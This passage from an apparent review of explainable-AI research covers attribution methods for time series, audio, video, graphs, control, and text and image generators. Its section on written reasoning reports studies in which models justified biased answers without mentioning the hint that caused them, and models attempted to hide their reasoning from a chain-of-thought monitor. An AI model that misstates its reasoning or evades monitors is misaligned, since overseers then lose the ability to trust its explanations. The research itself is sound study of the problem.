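If the kernel ignores all other hours, the shock appears as a sharp peak at hour 10. A smoothing kernel spreads it over the hours before and after, which suits a patient whose condition changes gradually but not a sudden event. In Langbein and colleagues' example of a brief market pulse, a symmetric kernel gave the pulse influence before it had happened, and a kernel that counted only earlier moments avoided this error. They regard the results of different kernels as answers to different questions. The choice of kernel often matters less for totals. If one feature's influence on a prediction is at least as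 great as another's at every hour, no kernel with only non-negative weights can reverse their order.

Researchers cannot avoid such choices by explaining all the outputs jointly. Biccari and colleagues proved that, for a model with several outputs, any rule that meets all four Shapley conditions must explain each output separately. Smoothing across hours breaks one of these conditions, because the shares at hour 10 then add up to a smoothed prediction instead of the model's actual prediction for that hour. Researchers can still combine the outputs into one number first, such as the day's average, and explain that number, but the theorem does not help them decide which number to use.

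### A short answer with 9,950 scores

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written. The probability that it gives the answer y, with T tokens, to the prompt x is therefore a product:

p(y | x) = ∏ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), for t = 1 to T

Each factor is a number that a researcher could explain, and earlier tokens of the answer are among the inputs that could receive credit. With a 50-token prompt and a 100-token answer, the first answer token has 50 possible influences, the next has 51, and the last has 149. The total is:

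50 × 100 + (0 + 1 + … + 99) = 5,000 + 4,950 = 9,950

A classifier given the same prompt would need 50 scores.

Interpreting so many scores is harder than computing them. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, explains that the amount of computation need not grow in proportion to the number of output tokens. Each time the input is altered, the calculation can store a value for every position in the answer. *TextGenSHAP* (2023) argues that separate explanations for each token become difficult to display as answers grow, and that this approach handles the correlations between neighbouring tokens' explanations badly. The 9,950 scores are themselves summaries, because many methods produce a separate score for each of the numbers that represent a token inside the model. *Inseq* (2023), a software toolkit for explaining text generation,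 calls combining these separate scores "a fundamental but often overlooked step".

The simplest way to summarize an answer as one number is to take its log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) explains this number. Because Shapley values are additive, a prompt word's value for the whole answer is the sum of its values for the separate tokens, so opposite effects on different tokens cancel.

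Suppose a prompt tells a model to decline an invitation politely, and the model answers "No thanks". The word "politely" makes a blunt "No" less likely as an opening, but makes "thanks" more likely to follow it:

| | Probability without "politely" | Probability with "politely" | Change in natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.69 |
| "thanks" after "No" | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.69 |
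| Whole answer | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

The word "politely" did not change the probability of the whole answer, because it halved the probability of one token and doubled that of the other. Adding the absolute changes in the two tokens' natural log probabilities gives 1.39. This total reflects the word's influence on the tokens, but it no longer matches the change in the answer's probability.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) lists five choices that determine what an attribution score means: the number to explain, what stays fixed, which part of the output is the target, how the model generates it, and which inputs may receive credit. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", which helps predict that an adjective comes next.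 If only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black".

Small changes in the number being explained can also change the explanation. A token's probability and the logarithm of that probability contain the same information, but in Nguyen's tests, explaining one instead of the other gave quite different rankings of the prompt tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.47 (1 would mean the same order). The tests used Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each input along a path from a blank input to the real one. Taking the logarithm changes those sensitivities.

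### Exact wording or meaning

A log-probability measures how likely a model is to produce one exact string of tokens. Removing a word from the prompt might lead the model to write "No, thank you" instead of "No thanks". The probability of the original answer would then fall, even though both replies mean the same thing.

The alternative is to let the model answer again and compare meanings. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, gave a language model lists of symptoms and asked which disease the patient was likely to have. They repeated the question with different subsets of the symptoms, and used a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For the original answer a and a new answer b, the score is the cosine similarity:

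similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. This measure tolerates rewording, but its results depend on how the separate model represents meaning. Two answers that name different diseases in otherwise identical sentences might score as close, even if the diseases need different treatment.

Generating new answers also adds randomness, because language models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. The calculation in the loan example uses the score for income alone twice, adding it in income's share and subtracting it in debt's. If a model with random outputs returned 0.6 the first time and 0.5 the second, income would get 0.45 instead of 0.4, and the shares would total 0.65 instead of 0.6.

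Naudot and colleagues make the shares add up to the correct total again by storing one answer for each subset and reusing it. They warn that this can make the model look less random than it is. Averaging several answers per subset makes the shares more stable, but their total can still be wrong if the calculation draws new answers each time it uses a subset.

Neither quantity suits every purpose. A lawyer asking why a draft contract contains a particular phrase needs an explanation of the exact wording, while someone asking a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together cares about the meaning of the answer.

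### Pictures made from noise

Diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, start from random noise and remove it over many steps, guided by a prompt. The same prompt produces different pictures when the starting noise differs. If a researcher removes the word "hat" from a prompt and generates a new picture, any change may come from the missing word or from the new noise.

Franceschi and colleagues handle random outputs by using the same noise on both sides of each comparison. Suppose a model outputs "yes" half the time, whether or not a feature is present. Two independent runs, one with the feature and one without, would still disagree half the time, making the feature seem influential. If the runs shared the same noise, they would always agree. In image generation, this method would isolate the effect of a word in the prompt for one noise pattern. Finding the word's usual effect would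 require repeating the comparison with many patterns.

Diffusion models produce their output in steps, so a researcher must also choose what to explain: how the prompt affected the final output, what shaped an intermediate state, or which step settled the result. Nguyen discusses diffusion models that produce text, but the same options exist for those that produce images. Unlike an answer's log-probability, which is a sum over tokens, the final output's score does not break down into a sum over steps. To measure a step's importance, the researcher has to change that step and rerun the rest of the process.

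A finished picture also has no obvious score. For a picture of a hat, one could count the pixels that change or use a separate classifier's confidence that the picture shows a hat. If removing the word "red" from the prompt moves the hat to the left without altering its shape, many pixels will differ but the classifier's confidence may barely change. How important the word appears therefore depends on which score is used.

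### A classifier applied repeatedly

However, a language model is still a classifier, because at each step it assigns probabilities to the tokens in its vocabulary, just as an image classifier assigns them to labels. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) therefore holds that any attribution method for classification can explain a single step. The product formula extends this to a complete answer that the model has already given.

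*TextGenSHAP* seems to contradict this, since it says existing methods cannot be applied directly to generated text because a model never calculates the probabilities of all possible outputs. It is true that a model never does this, as a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens, far too many to list like a classifier's labels. But explaining one given answer requires only that answer's probability, which is easy to calculate.

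In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik and Bastian (2026) object instead that most existing methods rely on linear approximations and so miss much of how the tokens in generated text affect one another. If they are right, these methods give inaccurate scores, which a better method could correct, but this would not show that attribution is undefined for generated text. Their own method also measures second-order effects, meaning how a token's influence changes as the input changes.

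*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) formally defines an attribution method as a function τ(p, X, S, Y) that takes a language model p, an input X, a list S of sources within that input and a generated text Y, and returns a score for each source's influence. The definition does not specify how to measure influence. It could be the fall in the whole answer's log-probability when a source is missing, or the fall in the probability of one disputed word.

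Which of these quantities to explain is unsettled and depends on what someone intends to do with the result. Nguyen describes a developer investigating a false statement in a model's summary of a document. If the explanation can assign credit to the summary's own earlier words, they may get most of it, and the developer might conclude that the document played no part. An explanation restricted to the document could instead identify a passage that led to the false statement. The first result would lead the developer to change how the model generates text, and the second to look at the document.

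The choice also determines how to test the explanation. According to Nguyen, a deletion test should alter only the inputs that could receive credit, keep everything else fixed and measure the quantity the explanation was meant to explain. Two heatmaps of the same answer can then disagree and each pass its own test, so a benchmark that ranks attribution methods by a single test may favour whichever method was designed for the quantity that test measures.

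## Evidence on time series, audio, video, graphs and control

A subject can seem neglected because it has few papers, because reviewers did not search for the names its papers use, or because its methods fail when tested. Time series have a substantial literature, partly under other names, but the methods often do badly in tests where researchers know the right answer. Audio research is less developed and relies mostly on inspecting heatmaps by eye. Video, graphs and control are harder to judge, because general reviews often lack a category for them or file them under another heading.

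### Time series research under several names

In *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification*, Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022) surveyed ways of explaining models that label time series. Their Scopus search shows the yearly number of papers rising sharply from about 2019. They also looked for papers by other routes because different subfields use different vocabularies. For example, they note that research on shapelets has little in common with papers on deep learning.

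A shapelet is a short stretch of a series that is typical of one class, such as a double peak in a heartbeat. A classifier slides the shapelet s along a new series x and records the closest match:

d(x, s) = min over j of Σᵢ (xⱼ₊ᵢ − sᵢ)²

For the series 1, 2, 6, 2, 1 and the shapelet 2, 5, 2, the squared differences sum to 26, 1 and 26 at the three possible positions, so the distance is the smallest of these, 1. The classifier bases its decision on such distances, and a doctor can look at the shapelet and where it matched. This is a built-in explanation, but a search for "explainable AI" can easily miss a paper that calls it time series classification.

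Other surveys each cover a single application. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, García-García and Hidalgo (2025) warn that seasonality, correlation between successive values and sudden changes in how an economy behaves can make standard explanations unreliable. They describe versions of SHAP that score a whole window of past values instead of splitting the credit among separate months.

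Software also shows how much of this work is specific to time series. Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026), in *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub in December 2025. They narrowed 589 distinct projects to six packages that support time series, whereas an earlier survey had found only one as of 2022. The six packages contain 51 explanation methods, 16 of them newly designed for time series, and 52 tests of explanations, two of them newly designed for time series. Most of the other tests can run on time series but were designed for other data. The search left out projects with few users and anything that was not a Python package, so these figures cover the tools a practitioner is likely to find, not everything researchers have invented.

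### A benchmark with known answers

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested whether heatmaps find the readings that matter. They generated series with 50 features over 50 time steps, or 2,500 readings each. In most designs, they added 1 to a chosen block of readings for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so that only the block could reveal the label. The block varied in size, stayed in one place or moved, and covered a few features or a few time steps. In some designs, its position rather than its values revealed the label. Combining ten designs with seven ways of generating the background produced 70 datasets.

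The team trained four kinds of neural network and applied ten attribution methods to each, with randomly shuffled scores as a control. Two kinds were recurrent. The other two were a temporal convolutional network, which detects patterns along the time axis, and a transformer, which uses attention to relate different moments. The reported results come from networks that labelled more than 95% of series correctly.

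The team used a deletion test to see which readings a network needed, masking readings and measuring the fall in accuracy. They changed the test in two ways. They masked readings until the masked ones made up a set share of the total attribution, because readings with neighbouring ranks can have very different scores. They also replaced the masked readings with new values from the process that generated the background, which avoids the unrealistic inputs that masking normally creates. They then compared the highlighted readings with the known informative block, using precision (the share of highlighted readings that were informative) and recall (the share of informative readings that were highlighted).

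Most combinations of network and method failed. The heatmaps often marked the right moments but highlighted almost every feature in them. A doctor using such a map would learn when something happened to the patient but not which measurement showed it. Suppose the informative block covers 5 of the 50 features during 20 time steps, or 100 readings. A heatmap that highlights all 50 features during those steps marks 1,000 readings, so its recall is 100% but its precision is only 10%.

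The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of attribution method. The methods that caused the steepest falls in accuracy often had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep fall was a poor indicator of a good heatmap.

The same methods did much better when Ismail and colleagues gave each series to an image network as a picture, or rearranged it into a single long sequence. The problem therefore seems to come from having features and time as separate dimensions, though they could not explain the mechanism. They warn that this doesn't mean everyone should convert time series to images, because doing so often makes the model less accurate.

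### Scoring moments before features

Ismail and colleagues proposed a remedy, Temporal Saliency Rescaling, which works on top of any attribution method:

1. Produce the ordinary heatmap R(X) for the series X.
2. Mask all the features at one time step, produce the heatmap again and add up the absolute changes. This total is the time step's score. Repeat for every time step.
3. At each time step whose score passes a threshold, mask one feature at a time and add up the changes in the same way.
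4. Multiply the two scores to get the final score for each reading.

Suppose masking all of a patient's readings at 3 a.m. changes the heatmap by a total of 6, masking only the heart rate changes it by 4, and masking only the blood pressure changes it by 1. Multiplying the total by each individual change gives final scores for 3 a.m. of 24 for heart rate and 6 for blood pressure, so the two measurements no longer look equally important.

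The team tested this on the temporal convolutional network, using a score that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. With simple gradients (the output's sensitivity to each reading), rescaling raised the score from 0.331 to 0.399 when the informative block was in the middle of the series, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when the block moved. These improvements are clear but leave most of the problem unsolved. They also come from the benchmark that inspired the method.

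Rescaling is also slow. A series of 50 features and 50 time steps can require 2,551 heatmaps instead of one: the original, 50 for the time steps and up to 2,500 for individual readings. A faster version would mask each feature across the whole series. The formula in the published algorithm does this, although the algorithm's wording describes masking the feature at one moment. This version would give each feature one score for the whole series, so if heart rate mattered only at 3 a.m. and blood pressure only at noon, it would credit both measurements at both times.

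### Recurrent and state-space models

A recurrent network processes a series one step at a time and keeps a summary of the steps so far, called its state. The best-known type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), learns what to keep in the state and what to discard. In the benchmark, masking the readings that heatmaps ranked highest for the LSTM did not clearly hurt its performance more than masking random ones, whichever attribution method the team used.

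The way the state passes from step to step suggests a reason. The effect of an early reading on the final output is a product of many step-by-step effects, and a product of numbers below 1 shrinks quickly. A state-space model, which also carries a state forward, shows this in its simplest form:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ and yₜ = C hₜ

Here xₜ is the reading at time t, hₜ is the state, yₜ is the output, and A, B and C are learned numbers or tables of numbers. Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly shows that a reading at time s contributes C Aᵗ⁻ˢ B xₛ to the output at time t. A reading from 50 steps ago has 0.5% of the weight of the current one if A is 0.9, and 61% if A is 0.99.

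For this simple model, the contributions are exact and, if the state starts at zero, add up to the output, so nobody needs a separate explanation method. Modern state-space models stack many such layers with non-linear steps between them, and some let A and B depend on the input. The effect of one reading then depends on later readings, and the exact formula no longer applies to the whole model.

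A low score for an early reading can be correct, because the model may have forgotten the reading, but forgetting is a weak explanation for low scores on this benchmark. Its networks labelled over 95% of the series correctly, so they must have retained something from the informative block, wherever it was. Ismail and some of the same colleagues had earlier modified the LSTM so that it could attend directly to inputs from different time steps. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) instead changed the training so that a network's output stays stable when low-scoring inputs are masked. On the same benchmark, this improved heatmaps for the modified LSTM and the temporal convolutional network, while transformers had the worst heatmaps. None of these tests included a state-space model.

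### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Real data rarely come with a known block of informative readings, so most researchers depend on deletion tests. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) checked whether these tests agree with the right answer when it is known. Each series had one feature and 150 time steps of noise, plus a pattern such as a pulse, a wave or a slope. The two classes contained the same pattern and differed only in its strength or length. The team trained two image-style networks adapted to time series on the eight resulting datasets and applied three attribution methods.

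Their deletion score compares two orders of removal:

DS = (1/m) Σ (pₖ when the least relevant readings go first − pₖ when the most relevant go first), summed over k = 1 to m

Here pₖ is the model's probability for the label after k removals. A higher score means a better attribution. The other score measures how well the attribution locates the pattern, with 0 for a random guess and 1 for a perfect match.

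The two scores often disagreed. In seven of the eight datasets, attributions located the pattern better in the class where it was stronger or longer, but the deletion score favoured the other class in six of the eight. One attribution method, which hides readings and records the change in output, scored 0.681 for locating strong waves and 0.308 for weak ones. When the team replaced readings with zeros, the method's deletion scores were 0.231 for strong waves and 0.561 for weak ones. Across individual series, the average correlation between the two kinds of score ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

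Baer and colleagues do not conclude that the deletion score is always at fault. A network may recognise a raised level as soon as it begins, in which case a faithful attribution would mark only that moment and lose points for missing the rest. But the disagreement weakens claims that rest on deletion alone. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) presents a method that divides credit among groups of related features over stretches of time and that beat its rivals in deletion tests on four real datasets. The paper also tests the method against known answers, but acknowledges that this test may favour the method because the answers were built from the same kind of groups.

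The choice of software package can change the explanation. Peter and colleagues trained a network to detect right bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical signal, from electrocardiograms (ECGs). They ran Integrated Gradients in two packages with the same settings. Over 443 test recordings, the average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.14, and no recording had a correlation above 0.5. In the example they show, only one package highlighted the M-shaped pattern that cardiologists look for. Four other methods gave identical results in both packages, so the problem may be limited to Integrated Gradients. The comparison also doesn't show that the problem is specific to time series, and the two packages might disagree just as much about photographs.

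Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, moved from artificial series to a working computer system. They ran a cluster of storage servers for 18 hours at a time, recorded 171 measurements every minute, and deliberately disconnected disks, cut network links or stopped programs. This produced 215 series, 83 of them without a fault. They tested 18 anomaly-detection programs, then checked whether the scores that three of the best gave to individual measurements pointed to the failed part.

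All three did barely better than chance. Their best results came from failures that affected 140 of the 171 measurements on average, where a random pick would be right 82% of the time. When a single disk failed, only four measurements counted as affected, and the results were among the worst. However, the labels mark only the parts that the engineers had disabled, not everything that changed as a result. A detector that responded to slower traffic elsewhere in the cluster could have an explanation that was faithful but useless for finding the broken disk. The team scored only the detectors' own outputs and did not test SHAP or other dedicated methods, so the result is weak evidence about those methods.

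Five language models did no better at explaining the same series. The best named an affected measurement 4% of the time when given pictures, statistics or descriptions of the measurements. *TimeLitmus* (2026) tested language models that forecast series and explain their forecasts. On traffic data, most of the models cited factors in the series in over 90% of cases, but the benchmark's score for agreement between those claims and the models' behaviour was below 22%.

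All the attribution methods above produce a list of scores. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that no such list can faithfully explain a time series model as a whole. Suppose rain raises a river, and the river's level then raises a flood forecast. A list can score rain and river level separately, but it cannot show that rain affects the forecast through the river level. The paper therefore argues for a diagram of directed links between variables. This conclusion depends on requiring an explanation to show such links, and someone who only wants to know which sensors to maintain may not need them.

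### Patient records turned into tables

In health research, information about time can be lost from the data before anyone explains the model. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (Di Martino and Delmastro, 2022) calls electronic health records the major source of tabular data in clinical settings, but also describes them as longitudinal, meaning that they follow a patient over time. A review that sorts papers by data type would count a model built on a table of these records under tabular data.

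Suppose a blood test for kidney function gives one patient readings of 80, 100 and 140, and another patient 140, 100 and 80. Higher values are worse, so the first patient is deteriorating and the second is recovering. A table with columns for the average, lowest and highest reading would show 107, 80 and 140 for both patients. SHAP can divide the credit among those three columns, but it can't show that the trend mattered, because the trend wasn't in the model's input. Adding a column for the change between the first and last reading would restore that information, but someone has to think of it in advance.

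In *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction*, Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023) reviewed 89 papers, most of them on predicting patients' future health. Text and health records accounted for the largest shares, while they associate medical images more with diagnosis. These predictions depend on how a patient changes, and Mesinovic and colleagues say that earlier reviews paid too little attention to trends over time and to recurrent models. So a reviewer who searched for diagnosis would find mostly work on scans, and might miss much of the work in which time matters.

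### Audio

Researchers usually convert an audio recording into a spectrogram, an image with time on one axis, pitch on the other and loudness shown as brightness. Image methods such as Grad-CAM can then draw a heatmap on it. According to *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026), explanation research on audio is much less developed than on images or language, and in most studies researchers judge the heatmaps by eye. Speech was also nearly absent from the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues counted.

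Audio still has dedicated surveys. *Audio Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers both general methods applied to sound and methods designed for it. *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, by Shankar, Goh and colleagues, covers the detection of cognitive decline from speech. Some audio work also appears under time series. For example, the survey by Theissler and colleagues includes SoundLIME, a version of LIME for music.

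Most listeners cannot tell from a bright patch on a spectrogram heatmap what it would sound like, so these heatmaps are of limited use to them. *Towards Sonification in Multimodal and User-friendly Explainable Artificial Intelligence* argues that for audio tasks, explanations people can hear are more intuitive than pictures. In *AudioMNIST*, Becker, Vielhaben and colleagues (2023) published 30,000 recordings of spoken English digits for research on audio explanations, and also proposed audible heatmaps, which turn the attribution into sound. Yet *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) describes many existing approaches as visual or numerical.

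A picture can help an expert if it shows the right quantity, which for speech may be frequency. Peter and colleagues trained a network to tell male from female speakers saying "nine", and it labelled every test recording correctly. They explained its labels for two recordings with DFT-LRP, the only one of the 51 methods in their review that can give scores to frequencies. The scores were scattered across the peaks and troughs of the raw sound wave, but when calculated for frequencies, the highest scores fell within the normal range for the speaker's voice, about 90–155 Hz for men and 165–255 Hz for women. An earlier version of the digit study, *AudioMNIST* (2018), also found that a network using spectrograms relied mainly on low frequencies to tell the speakers' sex.

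DFT-LRP starts from scores Rₜ for each moment of the recording. A Fourier transform expresses the sound as a sum of frequencies, so each value xₜ is a sum of contributions cₖ,ₜ from frequencies k. The method passes each moment's score on to the frequencies in proportion:

Rₖ = Σₜ (cₖ,ₜ / xₜ) Rₜ

If a value of 5 consists of 4 from a low frequency and 1 from a high one, its score of 0.5 is split into 0.4 for the low frequency and 0.1 for the high one. This changes the units of the explanation without changing the network.

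Testing such explanations is harder. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* proposes altering bands of frequencies and measuring the effect on a model that detects faulty machines by sound. This suits the data better than greying out patches of a picture, but Peter and colleagues note that even a small change to one frequency can alter the whole recording. None of the 52 tests in their review was designed for frequency-based explanations.

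### Video, graphs and control

Van Mourik and colleagues classify video as visual data because video models resemble image models, so their grids cannot show a gap in research on video. Theissler and colleagues include under time series a network that recognises actions from the changing positions of a person's joints, a task that other reviewers might classify as video.

Applying the usual image explanation to video produces one heatmap per frame, or 250 for a ten-second clip at 25 frames a second. Each heatmap can show where the evidence is in its frame, but the order of the frames may matter more. For example, a clip of a door opening has the same frames as a clip of it closing, but in reverse order. Heatmaps that highlight the door in both clips do not show whether the model used the direction of movement. A more direct test would be to play the frames backwards and check whether the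 label changes.

Graph data consist of items and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. An explanation can mark a small part of the graph, such as the group of atoms that led a model to predict toxicity. Finding the best part is hard because the number of candidates doubles with every link. 10 links have 1,024 possible subsets, and 30 have more than a billion. Deleting parts of a graph is also a problem, because removing a bond may leave a molecule that cannot exist. Van Mourik and colleagues do not include graphs as an input type. Their abstract reports a gap for "feature graphs", by which they mean charts, but a reader could mistake this for a gap in research on graph data.

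In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Its choice of action can look like classification, and a heatmap of a robot's camera image may show what influenced a left turn. The heatmap leaves out what the robot stood to gain. If the reward is a sum of parts, the expected total for an action splits in the same way, provided that the robot's later behaviour stays fixed:

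Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Here s is the situation, a is the action and each Q is an expected total future reward. Suppose turning left is worth 6 for speed and 3 for safety, while going straight is worth 8 and −2. The robot turns left because that has the higher total, 9 against 6. It gains 5 in safety and loses only 2 in speed, a trade-off that a score for each pixel could not show.

Control also has its own explainability literature. Stanzione and colleagues cite a 2021 review of explainability in deep reinforcement learning and a 2025 method that extracts readable rules from a system that manages energy in groups of buildings.

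### Low demand and easy transfer

Some gaps may be harmless, either because few people need explanations of that type of data or because methods developed for images already work on it. Low demand is a weak explanation for the gap in time series, which are common in hospitals, factories and finance. Theissler and colleagues suggest that convenience matters more. Images come with large public datasets, and anyone can check that a heatmap for "rooster" highlights the comb, but many time series mean nothing to a viewer without specialist knowledge.

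A better defence is that image methods run on spectrograms and video frames with little change. Ismail and colleagues also found heatmaps fairly accurate for series presented as pictures. However, a method that runs on new data may still highlight parts of the data that mean nothing to its users. In a study described by Theissler and colleagues, two doctors said that the highlighted sections of ECGs had no medical significance because they did not cover entire intervals. On a second dataset, the doctors judged about half of the explanations correct. *L2GTX* (2026) responds to this problem by describing a model in terms of events, such as rising trends and peaks, instead of separate moments.

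The defence is also based mostly on classification. Peter and colleagues expect many of the faults they found to affect forecasting and anomaly detection too. They say XAI researchers have studied those tasks even less, despite their practical importance.

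## Evidence on models that generate text and images

In spring 2025, two teams of reviewers searched for research on explaining generative models. One team included four studies of diffusion models, the image generators that start from random noise. The other team, which searched only for work on diffusion models, included 81. Whether XAI seems to neglect image generators therefore depends on which review one reads. The evidence also differs between language models, image and video generators, and models that combine several types of data.

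### Four studies or 81

Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, found no earlier review of XAI for generative models in general, though a few surveys covered language models. Schneider chose works to illustrate ideas, not to count them, and argued that explanations of generated output have to meet new needs. A page of text may contain one invented fact among twenty true ones, so an explanation should help the reader check the text. People also revise generated text and pictures by changing the prompt, so they need to know which words to change.

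For a later review, *Explainable Generative AI* (2026), a different team searched six databases in April 2025 for records with both an XAI term and a term such as "generative AI", excluding preprints. They found 261 records and kept 18 reviews and 45 primary studies, 27 of them from 2024. Most of the studies used methods such as LIME and SHAP, either unchanged or adapted, and few proposed methods designed for generative models. Thirteen of the 45 included a technique that nobody had evaluated. Many others measured how well the model performed, which does not show whether the explanation was right.

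Even the figure of 45 is too high for work that explains generated output, because it includes studies of other tasks. One study used LIME and SHAP on a language model adapted to detect cyber-harassment, which is a classification task. Another used Grad-CAM to highlight the differences between real photographs and images made by diffusion models. Its heatmaps explain how a detector recognises generated images, not how the diffusion models made them.

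For *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability* (2025), Lakhani, Wu and colleagues searched for research on how diffusion models work internally and on explanations of their outputs.

| | *Explainable Generative AI* | Lakhani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date of search | April 2025 | March 2025 |
| Subject | XAI for generative AI | Interpretability of diffusion models |
| Preprints | Excluded | Included |
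| Records found | 261 | 1,489 |
| Primary studies kept | 45 | 81 |
| Of these, on diffusion models | 4 | 81 |

Preprints explain some of the difference between the two searches, and vocabulary probably explains much of the rest. Of the 81 studies that Lakhani and colleagues found, the largest group (35) analyses latent space, the compressed internal representations in which a model builds a picture. Researchers who write about a diffusion model's latent space have little reason to put "XAI" or "generative AI" in the abstract. The growth of the field cannot explain the difference, because the searches took place within weeks of each other.

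### Scoring the prompt

When a language model answers a question about a document, attribution can show which sentences it relied on. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the idea behind LIME by removing sentences from the document and measuring how the probability of the model's original answer changes. In tests on summarization and question answering, deleting the sentences it weighted most heavily lowered that probability more than deleting those chosen by attention, gradients or similarity of meaning.

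That deletion test measures almost the same quantity that ContextCite fits its weights to predict. It is good evidence that ContextCite finds sentences that affect the exact wording of an answer, but it does not show that those sentences are true or that the model read them correctly. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) applies a similar approach to the instructions people give image editors.

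Prompt attribution also cannot trace an answer to what the model learned in training, however accurate the scores are. If someone asks who wrote *Middlemarch* and the model answers "George Eliot", every input word may get a sensible score, but the fact came from training. Explaining where the answer came from requires examining the model's internal workings or its training data.

### Reasoning that the model writes

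A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This is appealing as an explanation because it is in plain language and needs no extra method, but the steps are also generated text and may not be the ones that produced the answer.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models began to favour (A), and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. They justified the wrong answers with plausible arguments about the questions, and only one of 426 explanations supporting such answers mentioned the pattern.

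The experiment does not require access to the model's internals, because the researchers introduced the cause themselves. They knew that the order of the answers had changed the model's choice, so an explanation that didn't mention the order was incomplete. The same design can test any model that writes out its reasoning.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models trained to reason at length mention hints that change their answers. The researchers added hints to questions, such as a note giving a supposed answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These rates are far higher than the one in 426 from the earlier study, but the two studies used different models and kinds of hint, so the difference is not evidence of a trend.

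Tests that use hints of this kind may also understate how informative written reasoning can be, because a model can copy a suggested answer without writing out any steps. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), from Google DeepMind, studied tasks hard enough that the model had to write out intermediate steps, and found that models had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor that read their reasoning. Written reasoning is therefore more informative when the model depends on it, but a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether it did.

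Researchers can also judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Suppose a chatbot refuses to recommend a dose of a drug and explains that the dose is dangerous. A reader would predict that it will also refuse a larger dose, and a researcher can test that prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that language models' explanations of themselves help with such predictions, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares these explanations with attribution scores put into words. The first finding is compatible with the earlier results, because an explanation can improve predictions on average and still leave out the hint that decided a particular answer.

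### Circuits inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability looks for the cause of an answer in the network itself. Its basic units are *features*, properties that the network represents internally, and *circuits*, sets of connected components that together perform a task. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe the field's main experimental technique, activation patching:

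1. Run the model on a normal prompt and save its internal values.
2. Run it on an altered prompt that produces a different answer.
3. Run the altered prompt again, but replace the values of one component with those saved in step 1.

If the original answer returns, that component carried information that mattered. Researchers often express the effect as a fraction:

restoration = (patched score − altered score) / (normal score − altered score)

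Suppose the model favours the right name by 4 points on the normal prompt and by 0 on the altered one. If patching one component raises the lead to 3 points, the patch restores 75% of the effect.

In 2022, Wang and colleagues applied a refined version of this technique to GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". They traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words, and sorted them into seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others stop the model from choosing the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

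Unlike this explanation, a heatmap might highlight "Mary" and both mentions of "John" but would not show that the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name. However, this explanation took a great deal of work and covers only one type of sentence in a small model.

Patching can also mislead researchers about what causes a model's answer. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterexample in which an edit changes the answer through a route that the model was not using beforehand, so the edit does not identify the original cause. Conversely, patching can miss a route that the network normally uses, because a second route may produce the same answer when the first is blocked.

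Researchers have nevertheless published many studies of this kind. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) found 140 mechanistic papers on how language models handle syntax alone, using more than 80 methods. It reports that most of these papers analyse models at a "global" level, meaning that they study large internal representations rather than single neurons. Most XAI reviews use "global" differently, so this result cannot be compared with the 64% of conference papers that explained single outputs.

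### What sparse autoencoders do

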